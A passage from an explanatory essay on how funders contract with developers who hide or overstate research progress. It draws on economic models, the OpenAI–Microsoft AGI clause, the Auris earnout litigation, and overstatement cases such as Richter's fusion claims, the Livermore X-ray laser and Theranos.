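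The best contract in Green and Taylor's model starts with a period of guaranteed funding, during which the funder requires no reports. This period ends at a soft deadline, when the funder asks whether the developer has made the first breakthrough. If the developer says yes, it gets a fixed and fairly short time to finish, and the funder cancels the project if it is still unfinished after that. If the developer says no, the project goes on probation, and the funder cancels it at random, with the same probability each month. A developer that makes the breakthrough during probation reports it and gets the same fixed time to finish.

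Suppose each breakthrough takes a year of work on average, the work costs $10 million a year, and the finished project is worth $100 million. Suppose also that the developer could divert all the money meant for the work. Green and Taylor's formulas then give a soft deadline at about 24 months, another 16 months to finish after the developer reports progress, and a 6 per cent risk of cancellation in each month of probation.

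A developer with no breakthrough could lie at the soft deadline and divert the money for the 16 months until the hard one. If it admitted it had no breakthrough and still diverted the money, the funding would also last 16 months on average before the funder cancelled. Lying therefore gains it nothing, and the reward for success is just large enough to make working as attractive as diverting. A developer that has made the breakthrough wants to report it, because on probation it would risk losing a half-finished project. The funder would like to allow such a developer more than 16 months, but then a developer without a breakthrough would gain by lying. This constraint against faking determines the structure of the whole contract.

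Even the best contract loses about $13 million of the project's expected value, because the funder sometimes cancels a sound project. A developer that worked until the project was done would create $80 million of value on average, which is the $100 million minus two years of costs. Under the best contract, the project succeeds about 84 per cent of the time, and the developer can expect about $33 million and the funder about $34 million.

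Green and Taylor know of no funder that writes a lottery into its contracts. They point to vague penalties, such as a warning from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency for medical research, that grantees with very late reports "risk losing funding". Grantees cannot tell how much lateness the agency will tolerate, so the deadline is somewhat random to them. The comparison is loose because the warning concerns late paperwork rather than a lack of progress.

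The evidence that developers fake progress is firmer. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86 per cent of software practitioners said they had come across false reporting, most often in estimates and status reports. They also find that a funder can gain by making progress reports slightly burdensome to submit, so some of the paperwork researchers resent may be useful.

Feng, Taylor and colleagues derive a similar contract in *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (2021) for a developer that privately observes setbacks. The project is complete once a set length of time passes without a setback. If a setback comes too late for the developer to finish by the deadline, the funder decides at random whether to cancel or grant an extension. A project can receive several extensions, run far over budget and still be cancelled. They mention the FBI's Virtual Case File software, which the bureau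 abandoned in 2005 after spending $170 million. They argue that even the best available contract will sometimes end this way, so a costly cancellation is weak evidence of bad management, though they do not show that the FBI managed its project well.

### Why good news should not change the pay

Green and Taylor's developer is tempted to claim progress it has not made, whereas the developer in Li's *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) is tempted to hide progress it has made.

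In Li's model, neither side knows at first whether the project is good. Success is public, and either kind of project can succeed, though a good one is more likely to. While working, the developer may also make a finding, which only it sees, that shows the project is good. The funder can commit to any payments based on success, reports or elapsed time, but can never take money from the developer. The developer bears the cost of its own effort, and the funder cannot see whether the developer is working.

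Suppose a period of work costs the developer 1, and the chance of success in that period is 0.2 in a good project and 0.05 in a bad one. One period is left. A developer without a finding thinks the project is equally likely to be good or bad. The chance of success is then the average, 0.125, so the developer will work only for a success bonus of at least 1 ÷ 0.125 = 8. A developer with a finding knows the chance is 0.2 and will work for a bonus of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.

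A funder who could see the finding would offer 5 to a developer that had one and 8 to a developer that did not. A funder who relies on reports runs into trouble if it tries the same thing:

| | Reports a finding, bonus of 5 | Reports nothing, bonus of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with a finding | 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0 | 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 0.6 |
| Developer without a finding | 0, by not working (working would earn 0.125 × 5 − 1 = −0.375) | 0.125 × 8 − 1 = 0 |

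The funder has reason to pay less after good news, so the developer conceals it. The developer gains 0.6 by concealing a finding and nothing by faking one.

The funder might offer 0.6 for a report of good news, on top of the bonus of 5. A developer with a finding would then be willing to report it. But a developer without one would also claim the 0.6 and do no work, so the payment would end concealment but encourage false reports.

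Requiring proof of the finding would prevent the developer from faking it. It would not save the funder any money, because a developer with proof can hide it and work for the bonus of 8. To get the developer to disclose the proof, the funder has to pay at least the 0.6 that staying silent is worth to the developer, and it could have spent the same amount by leaving the bonus at 8. Li proves that, in general, the same contract is optimal whether or not the developer can prove its findings, and the funder does no better with proof than without it.

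This is consistent with Milgrom's unraveling argument, which assumes that the developer wants a high valuation. Li's developer earns more when the funder doubts the project, so it wants the funder to interpret silence sceptically.

The funder's best response is to stop paying for reports and post a schedule of bonuses based on when the developer succeeds. In the example, it would pay 8 for success in the current period and 5 for success at any later time, whatever the developer has found. When the bonus drops to 5, a developer without a finding stops working, since it would expect to earn less than 0.625 from effort that costs 1. A developer with a finding continues until it succeeds. How long the work lasts therefore still depends on the finding, without the funder having to ask about it.

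Li's own three-period example shows how the bonuses change over time. Effort again costs 1, the chance of success is 0.5 in a good project and 0.1 in a bad one, and the developer is initially 75 per cent sure that the project is good. If findings were public, the funder would offer 3.68 in each of the first three periods until a finding appeared, and 2 from then on. With private findings it offers 3.57, then 3.61, then 3.68, and 2 in every later period, regardless of reports. The bonus starts lower because a developer that makes a finding in the first period can expect two more periods of bonuses well above the 2 it would then need, which gives it an extra reason to work early. The bonus has to rise as the research stage nears its end because fewer of these periods remain.

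Private findings can hurt both sides. In another of Li's examples, the funder keeps a developer without a finding working for six periods if findings are public, but for only five if they are private. The developer's expected gain falls from 0.35 to 0.21. More informative experiments can also do harm. When Li raises the chance of a finding in a good project from 35 to 40 per cent a period, working without a finding becomes more discouraging, and it costs more to keep a developer without one at work. The funder shortens the research stage from three periods to two, and both sides end up worse off.

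Some contracts that use reports are as good for the funder as a plain list of dates, but the list is better if reporting adds any expense. The result also requires the finding to show conclusively whether the project is good. If the finding is almost conclusive, a list of dates is almost the best contract. Li has no general answer for weaker findings.

Li sees a parallel in the NIH, which uses annual progress reports to decide whether to continue a grant but generally sets the amount for each year when it first makes the award. The parallel is partial because NIH grants pay for the costs of research rather than for success, and the agency acts on the reports, whereas the funder Li describes could leave them unread. As evidence that researchers hold back results, Li cites a 1990s survey in which 19.8 per cent of life-science faculty had delayed publication by more than six months at least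 once in three years, though those researchers may well have told their funders in the meantime.

Li disagrees with Green and Taylor about the value of reports, largely because they make different assumptions about who bears the cost of continuing. Li's developer quits when the bonus falls too low to justify its effort. In frontier research, the funder usually pays for the staff and the machines, so a salaried team loses little by carrying on. Such a team resembles Green and Taylor's developer, which benefits from every month of funding and fears cancellation. The assumption matters even more for bad news. In one extension of Li's model, a developer that learns the project is bad has no reason to hide it, because the bonus no longer covers its effort and it prefers to stop, but a team that depends on the funder's money would have a strong reason to hide it.

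### What the contracts take for granted

Green and Taylor's funder has to cancel sound projects at random, and Li's has to keep paying a high bonus after learning that a lower one would be enough. Either funder would be tempted to break its commitment. Feng and colleagues study a funder that cannot commit to random cancellation. It would rather extend a project than cancel it, and the developer knows this. The funder therefore grants a longer schedule at the outset, even though the project is now worth less to it, because a longer schedule makes it less likely that it will have to decide whether to cancel. In Li's model, a funder without commitment would cut the bonus as soon as it heard of a finding. Developers would therefore stay silent while a higher bonus was still available, and for some values of the odds no developer ever reports anything.

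A developer with several willing investors may also be able to dictate the terms. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a developer that wants funding to last as long as possible and chooses what to report, and an investor that can stop funding at any time. If the project looks promising enough at the start, the developer promises only to announce when it is finished, and it delays even that announcement to keep the money coming. A less promising project requires more disclosure, because the investor will not begin unless the developer also promises to admit by an interim date if it has missed its milestone.

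Green and Taylor assume that the developer gets nothing from success except its pay, which is untrue of many scientists. Caring about success makes a developer cheaper to employ, but not necessarily more candid. Suppose that, in the example with bonuses of 8 and 5, success is worth 3 to the developer apart from its pay. The funder can cut the bonuses to 5 and 2, but the gap between them is still 3, so concealing a finding still gains the developer 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The temptation to conceal disappears completely only when the developer values success at 8 or more and would work for no bonus. The problem is harder when a scientist values the research more than the result, because such a scientist may want to continue however poor the odds are. Green and Taylor's account of diversion includes scientists who spend a grant on an unauthorised pet project.

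In all these models, the funder cannot see the evidence but has the expertise to know how long a breakthrough usually takes and how likely a good project is to succeed. It needs these numbers to set the deadlines and bonuses. A non-expert funder would have to get them from someone else, most conveniently the developer. If the developer in Green and Taylor's example persuaded the funder that each breakthrough takes 15 months instead of 12, the best contract would change, and a developer that diverted everything could then expect about 43 months of funding instead of 39.

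Finally, the contracts need a success that both sides recognise. Li relaxes this slightly by letting the developer see a success first and choose when to prove it. Rising bonuses would then be a mistake, at least if neither side minds waiting, because a developer that succeeded in the first period of the three-period example could earn an extra 0.11 by hiding the success until the third. But Li still assumes that both sides agree on what a success is. That is a safe assumption when a reactor has to deliver power to the grid, but the two sides could easily disagree about whether an AI system has reached general intelligence, on which OpenAI and Microsoft once made some of their contractual rights depend. A developer that judges its own success can fake or conceal it, just as it can a finding, and a list of bonuses by date does not protect the funder against that.

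## Payments and rights that depend on a technical milestone

A milestone clause makes a payment, a right or continued funding depend on a stated technical result. The parties must settle what counts as that result, who decides whether the developer has achieved it, and what evidence the decider may see. OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, chose a milestone that makes all three hard to settle, and they rewrote the terms several times between 2019 and 2026.

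### Microsoft's rights until AGI

OpenAI (2019) announced in July that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its preferred partner for selling some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI loosely described AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found nearly the same words in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

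Developers usually get paid for reaching a milestone, but reaching AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to its funder, Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access by deciding that the technology had become AGI. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* describes the clause as a safeguard against Microsoft misusing AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, provided it no longer needed Microsoft's money and computers, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration or none. Microsoft depended on OpenAI both for evidence of progress and for the decision about whether the technology was AGI. The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. That view was a judgement about research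 progress, and Microsoft needed it to remain correct throughout the contract.

The companies added a financial test in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. Microsoft's maximum was then $92 billion, and The Information put the total for the earliest investors at about $100 billion.

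heise online reported that a model would have to earn this money, which would be a very different test. An accountant can check profits that a company has earned, and Microsoft would probably have collected most of its return before losing its rights. Whether a system *could* earn $100 billion is a forecast, and it depends on prices and rivals as much as on the system. OpenAI was heading for a loss of about $5 billion in 2024, and it could in principle have passed the test without ever making a profit.

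An early declaration would still have favoured OpenAI, but Microsoft now had to approve the method for determining whether AGI had been achieved. Microsoft was also better able to judge the new question than the old one, since forecasting software profits is part of its business. How much it gained is uncertain because accounts of the change differ. The Decoder describes the profit test as an expansion of the original clause, which might have given OpenAI a second way to trigger it. In the passage that Willison quotes from The Information, however, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it met the profit test. The Wall Street Journal reported that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, so on either reading a declaration could have left it without OpenAI's AGI or the right to build one.

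OpenAI (2025) announced new terms on 28 October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft could now pursue AGI itself, and it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI came sooner. If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would still lose its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

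*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20 per cent. If OpenAI had sales of $50 billion a year, getting AGI verified a year earlier would save it $10 billion. Microsoft would lose that $10 billion but might recover about $2.7 billion through the value of its roughly 27 per cent stake in OpenAI. OpenAI therefore still gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, but Microsoft had less to lose than before.

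The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI. It could not prevent a late one, because it would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, but the terms gave OpenAI little reason to delay. It is harder to judge whether the panel would have made Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI. When it announced the panel, OpenAI did not name the members or explain how the companies would choose them, what definition they would apply or what they could see. Microsoft probably already had better access than most funders, since its research rights covered OpenAI's confidential methods and even models intended only for internal use. Those rights would have ended if the panel had confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, at the time when Microsoft would most have wanted to know what OpenAI was doing.

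On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not include the definition. The two companies' incentives had not changed, but other companies now had a stake in when AGI was declared. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Some of Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights lasted only until AGI, so Amazon, a rival cloud provider, would presumably have gained from an early declaration. Amazon may well have seen the definition in private, but an investor who had not would have had to value OpenAI without knowing what would end its obligations to Microsoft.

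Two months later the companies dropped the condition. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and Foley both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Under the announced terms, neither company gains from an early or late declaration of AGI, and they can calculate what OpenAI owes from the date and OpenAI's accounts.

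This somewhat resembles Li's result that a funder who cannot see findings can do best with payments that ignore the developer's reports. But Li's funder pays the developer to get it to work, whereas here the developer, OpenAI, pays the funder, Microsoft. The companies gave flexibility, certainty and predictability as their reasons, but they had commercial reasons too. OpenAI already had cloud deals with Amazon and Google, and Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought the change should help distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking customers in. Microsoft remains a major shareholder, so it still has to judge OpenAI's research progress, even though the contractual payments it receives no longer depend on that progress.

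### A surgical robot and the wrong kind of approval

Medical companies can often let a regulator decide whether a milestone has been met. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, which was developing surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash and up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones. Lawyers call such a deferred payment an earnout. According to the Delaware Supreme Court in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), two of the milestones were sales targets. The other eight required 510(k) clearance, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives to a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

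After the sale, Johnson & Johnson ran the research, so it knew more about the robots' progress than Auris's former shareholders did. It also owed them the earnout payments, so it would save money if the robots failed. To protect the shareholders, the contract required Johnson & Johnson to give the robots the effort it usually gave its own "priority" devices and barred it from considering the cost of those payments in its decisions.

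Within days of closing its purchase of Auris, Johnson & Johnson set Auris's main robot, iPlatform, against a robot from its own Verb programme in a contest that took more than 80 Auris staff off their planned work. iPlatform won, and Johnson & Johnson then merged the two programmes, knowing that this would delay iPlatform. When the chief executive asked why the combined project was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the figure improved "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment". In 2020 the company wrote the milestone payments down to zero and booked a gain of about $984 million. It dropped the robot by the end of 2021 and never made any of the payments.

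The shareholders' representative, Fortis Advisors, sued, and in September 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery awarded it about $1.01 billion. The judge did not need to be an expert in robotics to see that Johnson & Johnson had broken its promise, because its own orthopaedic robot, Velys, served as a comparison, and the company had put Velys through nothing of the kind. For the damages, the judge multiplied each missed iPlatform payment by the chance of approval that the two sides had estimated at the time of the merger:

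0.75 × $400 million + 0.80 × $750 million = $900 million

The first term covers the first milestone, approval for general surgery, and the second covers five later milestones worth $150 million each. Because the court used these estimates, it did not have to decide how the research would have gone. Most of the remaining award was for fraud and interest.

The fraud concerned a different robot and a $100 million milestone. During the negotiations, Johnson & Johnson's chief executive told Auris that this milestone was so certain that Johnson & Johnson regarded it as an up-front payment. Seven weeks earlier, a patient had died in a study on which the milestone depended, and the FDA had since begun an inspection. Johnson & Johnson's deal team knew this, but Auris did not. The company argued that its analyses still gave an 85 per cent chance of success, but the Supreme Court held that reckless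 indifference to the truth was enough for fraud. The court added that silence alone would not have amounted to active concealment, but that as little as a nod or a wink could. The Court of Chancery did accept that Johnson & Johnson later made reasonable efforts to reach this milestone, though the company still missed it.

On appeal, in January 2026, the Supreme Court upheld most of the judgment but reversed the $300 million award for the first milestone. A few months after the merger, the FDA had ruled that new surgical robots like Auris's could no longer use the 510(k) route and would need De Novo approval instead. The Court of Chancery had treated the two as equivalent because the change would have made little difference to the robot's timing or cost. The Supreme Court disagreed because the contract named 510(k) clearance, the FDA had warned Auris before the deal that this route might be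 unavailable, and the parties could easily have written in an alternative. It upheld the award for the later milestones because the robot, once approved through De Novo, could have served as the existing device for further 510(k) clearances. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders, puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

The Auris contract let the FDA decide whether the milestone was met, which is about as good an arrangement as a contract can make. The FDA had the expertise, could demand evidence and had no share in the earnout. Auris's shareholders still lost $300 million because the contract named one category of approval and the FDA stopped using it for robots like theirs. They also had to sue to find out how Johnson & Johnson had treated their robot, in a case that involved 78 days of depositions and more than 1.5 million documents.

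### What an expert panel would need

No regulator certifies AGI, so the parties to a contract could use a panel of experts instead. Microsoft and OpenAI relied on this approach for only six months, and support for it comes more from argument than from experience.

A panel needs a definition it can apply. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at tasks that make up 60 per cent of all paid work, but most jobs include something it cannot do, so it could take over only 10 per cent of jobs completely. It would outperform humans at most economically valuable work if the panel counted tasks, but not if it counted jobs. The 2019 contract does not specify which to count, or whether to compare the system with average workers or the best ones, so experts with identical evidence could reach opposite verdicts. The profit test is more definite but requires economic forecasting, in which AI researchers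 have no special skill. The parties could instead agree on a list of tasks and a pass mark, but they might end up like the Auris shareholders if the list went out of date. A panel with some discretion could adapt, unlike a fixed test, but the parties would be letting it decide part of what they had agreed.

The panel would also need to see all the relevant evidence. OpenAI would want it to find that the milestone had been met, and would have reason to show its best results. Like the buyer facing Milgrom's seller, the panel would have to know how many other results there were. It would need to see the failures and be free to set its own tasks. Microsoft could have helped, because it had reason to want the opposite finding and its research rights might have let it point the panel to unfavourable evidence. Few funders are in that position. If the funder were a philanthropist with a small staff,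 the panel would hear an informed case only from the developer.

Independent panel members are hard to find when most qualified experts work for the developer or its competitors, and many of the rest may own shares in those companies. Any outside evaluator of AI faces this problem, but it is worse when billions of dollars depend on a single verdict. Each side could appoint one member and let those two choose a third, as in many arbitrations, but the third member would then often decide the matter alone.

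Finally, both sides have to accept the panel's verdict. They can agree beforehand that it will be final, which is quick but leaves no remedy if the panel is wrong. If the contract instead leaves the decision to the developer's board, the law may still limit the board's discretion. The Delaware Supreme Court explained in the Auris case that, under Delaware law, courts may require a party with discretion over a central term to use it reasonably and in good faith. If that law governed the 2019 contract, OpenAI's board could not have declared AGI merely to get rid of Microsoft. But the board might have been sincere and mistaken, and a judge would have found that very hard to establish. A panel of experts would be better able to catch such a mistake.

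Even if both sides accept a verdict on whether the developer reached the milestone, that verdict does not show whether the developer slowed the work, or timed its declaration, to suit itself. Johnson & Johnson and the Auris shareholders spent more than five years in court over a question like this, although neither side disputed what the FDA had decided.

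## Progress that developers overstate

Johnson & Johnson had to pay for assuring Auris that a $100 million milestone was practically certain, because lawyers for Auris's shareholders could later show a court what Johnson & Johnson's deal team knew. A funder hearing a confident developer has no such evidence and, without the expertise to judge the research, can't tell whether the developer is lying, exaggerating something true, making an honest mistake, or taking a hopeful view that other experts share.

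Suppose a team tells an investor that its new battery lasts for 1,000 charges. If none of its cells lasted that long and the figure came from testing a rival's battery, the claim is a fabrication. If one cell in twenty lasted that long and the team doesn't mention the other nineteen, it is exaggerating a real result, as AI developers do when they publish only their best test scores. If a faulty counter recorded every charge twice, the team has made a sincere error. If the cells have reached 600 charges with little wear, and battery experts disagree about whether they will reach 1,000, the team is being optimistic within the range of expert opinion.

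The cases differ in what the team believes and in what other competent people would conclude from the same evidence. Both are hard to establish, and some cases fall between lying and being mistaken, such as when a team suspects its counter is faulty and avoids checking it. The Delaware courts treated that sort of reckless indifference as fraud.

The four kinds of overstatement call for different checks, so it is worth trying to tell them apart. A non-expert can sometimes expose a fabrication by contacting the people who supposedly confirmed the result. Finding an error usually takes an expert who can repeat the work. No one can show that a claim is too optimistic while the answer is unknown, but a funder can ask several experts and see how far they disagree.

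### The Geiger counters on Huemul Island

In 1948 Ronald Richter, a young physicist from Europe, offered Argentina's president, Juan Perón, a simple way to produce unlimited cheap energy by controlled nuclear fusion. Mayo (2004), in *More on the Value of Ronald Richter's Work*, recalls that Perón was strongly inclined to believe any project led by a German scientist. Perón had also fallen out politically with the Argentine physicists who could have assessed the idea, so he did not ask them. He gave Richter unlimited funds and made him his personal representative in the Bariloche area, where Richter built a laboratory on Huemul Island. According to *Argentina Atomic Power*, a history written seventy years later, Perón announced on 24 March 1951 that the laboratory had achieved controlled thermonuclear reactions the month before.

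Perón had access to Richter's project but lacked the expertise to judge it, while Argentina's physicists, who had the expertise, were shut out because the project was secret. In *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive*, Luzuriaga (2005) thinks this secrecy and the physicists' distrust of the government delayed Richter's exposure.

Perón appointed a technical committee only after Richter had begun to behave erratically. Its five members included the physicist José Balseiro, whose rough calculations showed that the method could not work. The committee also concluded that the reactor's temperature was much too low for fusion. It still had to explain why Richter's Geiger counters, which detect radiation, responded when he ran the machine.

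The electrical engineer Mario Bancora found the reason in 1952, after Richter demonstrated the device for him. The reactor was an electric arc connected to an oscillating circuit, a design about fifty years old that radio pioneers had used to send signals. Such arcs give off ultraviolet light and strong electromagnetic disturbances, which set off Geiger counters without any fusion. The counters also responded more strongly when Richter added hydrogen, which a layman could easily have taken for proof of fusion, since hydrogen is a fusion fuel. Bancora explained that hydrogen cools the arc and raises its frequency, and that this was enough to affect the counters. To check this, he built the same arc in his own laboratory and got the same response from a counter 1.5 metres away.

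Perón could have watched every experiment on the island without finding the mistake. He would also have had trouble choosing the right expert, because the decisive check required knowledge of old radio equipment rather than fusion.

Richter probably believed his own claims. Luzuriaga infers this partly from Richter's failure to run any follow-up experiments, which is weak evidence because a fraud would have avoided them too. Richter's willingness to run the machine for a sceptical engineer also suggests he was sincere, although he may have had little choice. *Proyecto Huemul*, published by the international fusion project ITER, leaves open whether he was an impostor or "a scientific nut". Friedwardt Winterberg defended Richter in 2003, and suggested that the committee would have reached a different verdict if it had consulted a different German physicist. Bancora's experiment is a good answer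 to this because it did not depend on anyone's opinion of Richter's theory.

The committee reported in September 1952, and the government soon ended the project. Mayo puts the cost at at least $300 million in mid-1950s dollars, but takes the figure from another physicist's obituary rather than from financial records, so it may be far too high. Mayo argues that the affair would never have happened if the government had consulted qualified local scientists at the start.

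### Letters from Livermore

In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, was trying to build an X-ray laser, which would turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams that could destroy missiles. The work was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. The design of the whole defence depended on whether such a laser was possible, and a Soviet version could have threatened American satellites.

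Two of Livermore's scientists, Edward Teller and Lowell Wood, described the laser's progress directly to senior officials. Roy Woodruff, who managed the programme, thought they were misleading the officials. Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress.

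In December 1983 Teller told the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction to call the agreement "qualitative", meaning less close, and to explain that many physics questions remained open. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, reasoning that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

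Woodruff's objection to the first claim looks weaker given a memorandum he sent to Keyworth and others a few weeks later, in which he wrote that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". GAO found no accepted threshold between qualitative and quantitative agreement. Woodruff had more support for his objection to the second claim. George Miller, who later took over his job, told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not.

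A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a much brighter laser called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single laser module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down every land-based Soviet missile, if they all came into its view. Super-Excalibur was mainly theoretical, and nobody had tested it in a nuclear explosion. In another unsent letter, Woodruff judged a weapon like the one Teller described "not impossible, but very unlikely".

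These two statements do not contradict each other. If the chance of building such a weapon was 2 per cent, the weapon could potentially work but was very unlikely to. Batzel defended Teller's letters by saying that they contained many qualifiers and violated no law of physics. But an official without scientific training could easily have read "potentially" as one chance in three. A funder can reduce this confusion by asking the developer for a numerical probability, then asking someone else in the same laboratory for one.

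In April 1985, Wood briefed the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, William Casey, and told him that nuclear tests had produced a certain laser energy and efficiency. Woodruff disputed both figures, and Livermore discovered that summer that the underlying test results were wrong. Most of the Livermore scientists GAO consulted thought the energy claim had been technically correct based on the uncorrected results, if the energy was measured at the laser rather than at the target. This part of the dispute was therefore at least partly about a sincere error, though some of the scientists thought an outsider could misunderstand what Wood had said.

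Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985. In April 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory. A group opposed to the missile-defence programme made the details public that year. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that promising accounts of the laser had helped Livermore win more federal money.

GAO's findings mostly favoured Teller and Wood. Livermore's official presentations, including Woodruff's own, had contained statements similar to most of those Woodruff objected to, and the laboratory's scientists disagreed about whether the disputed statements were accurate. Two investigators appointed by the Energy Department had already concluded that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had presented their views as personal ones. One reported that the officials concerned did not feel misled. This is poor evidence that they were not misled, because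 people who have been misled are often unaware of it.

Fortney Stark, a Democratic congressman, called the audit inaccurate, misleading and biased, and demanded a retraction, as The Scientist (1989) reported. GAO refused and stood by its conclusions, but it acknowledged a serious limitation. It had compared Teller's and Wood's statements with the laboratory's official ones without trying to determine whether either set was correct. The similarity it found could mean that Teller's optimism was ordinary among experts, or that the whole laboratory was overselling the laser. There is some sign of overselling. In a draft that circulated only inside Livermore, Woodruff wrote that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept", but about two weeks later he included Super-Excalibur's brightness goal in a presentation to a group of senators.

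On this evidence, most of what Teller and Wood wrote was optimistic but within the range of opinion at Livermore. The funders needed opinions from people whose budgets did not depend on the laser, and they needed to hear the dissent. Woodruff spoke to Nitze for about two hours but left him nothing in writing, and he told GAO that he never had the chance to give his view to McFarlane or Casey. Batzel argued that the reader was a physicist who knew how to discount Teller's claims. That applied to Keyworth, who did hear from Woodruff, but hardly to McFarlane or Casey.

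### What Theranos told its investors

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The company raised more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint against its president, Ramesh Balwani (SEC, 2018). Prospective investors usually met Holmes, gave a blood sample for a demonstration, and received a binder of press articles, drug-company reports and financial forecasts. Many came away believing that Theranos's own analyser could perform the full range of laboratory tests.

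Theranos's own technology performed about 12 of the more than 200 tests the company sold. The company ran another 50 or 60 on other manufacturers' machines, modified to take small samples, and ran the rest on standard laboratory equipment or sent them to outside laboratories. According to Fortune (2016), the investment firm PFM alleged in a lawsuit that Balwani had said Theranos's own technology handled 99 to 99.9 per cent of requests.

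Holmes and Balwani also faked the evidence that a careful layman might have asked for. *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeal court's opinion in the criminal case, describes demonstrations in which guests thought a Theranos device was testing their blood. The device was actually running a "null protocol" while employees secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines. Holmes admitted that she had put the logos of Pfizer and two other drug companies on reports that praised the technology. Representatives of those companies testified that they had not validated the technology or allowed her to use their logos.

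Some of the other claims exaggerated real work. Theranos had contributed to a military study of burns, but investors heard that soldiers were using its technology on the battlefield. The SEC put the company's income from three Defense Department contracts at about $300,000, while one investor testified that he was told it had received $200 million from the department.

According to the SEC, Balwani was giving investors a 2014 revenue forecast of $120 million to $140 million in the same month that a firm valuing Theranos's shares was working from about $1 million. Most start-ups predict more than they achieve, so the higher forecast alone could have been honest optimism, but an investor who saw both figures could have become suspicious without knowing anything about blood tests. Funders can ask to see the figures a developer gives its insurers, valuers and tax authorities, who want them for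 different reasons.

Theranos employees knew that the device regularly failed quality checks, and they told Holmes and Balwani, who dismissed the warnings or blamed the failures on something else. Holmes and Balwani may have expected the technology to work eventually, but they were still lying about what the device could do at the time.

Press reports in late 2015 and an unannounced federal inspection revealed the truth. The inspection found that deficiencies at Theranos's laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy". A jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three who bought shares in 2014. It acquitted her on the charges concerning patients and could not agree on those concerning three investors who bought in late 2013. A second jury convicted Balwani, and the appeal court upheld both convictions. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's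 appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. American prosecutors have also brought fraud charges over false claims about AI.

Theranos's investors might have saved a great deal of money by calling Pfizer. Pfizer had no meaningful dealings with Theranos after 2008, and its representative recalled the company's answers to technical questions as "oblique, deflective, or evasive". Walgreens, the pharmacy chain that offered the tests, cut back its plans partly because so many customers were still having blood drawn from a vein with a needle, and anyone could have counted those customers. These checks are easier to think of in hindsight, but the investors could have made them. Perón had no comparable check, because nobody else had claimed to confirm Richter's result.

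### Drug candidates that advance too easily

These three cases became famous because the claims were so dramatic, so they cannot show how common overstatement is. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) studied a more ordinary setting, following 235 cancer drug candidates that entered first-phase trials, mostly to test safety, between 1990 and 2002. A company then had to decide whether to pay for a larger second-phase trial, which also tests whether the drug works, and later for a very large third-phase trial. All the sponsors were publicly traded. Guedj and Scharfstein classed sponsors with revenues below $30 million as early-stage firms, which typically had only one or two drugs in development.

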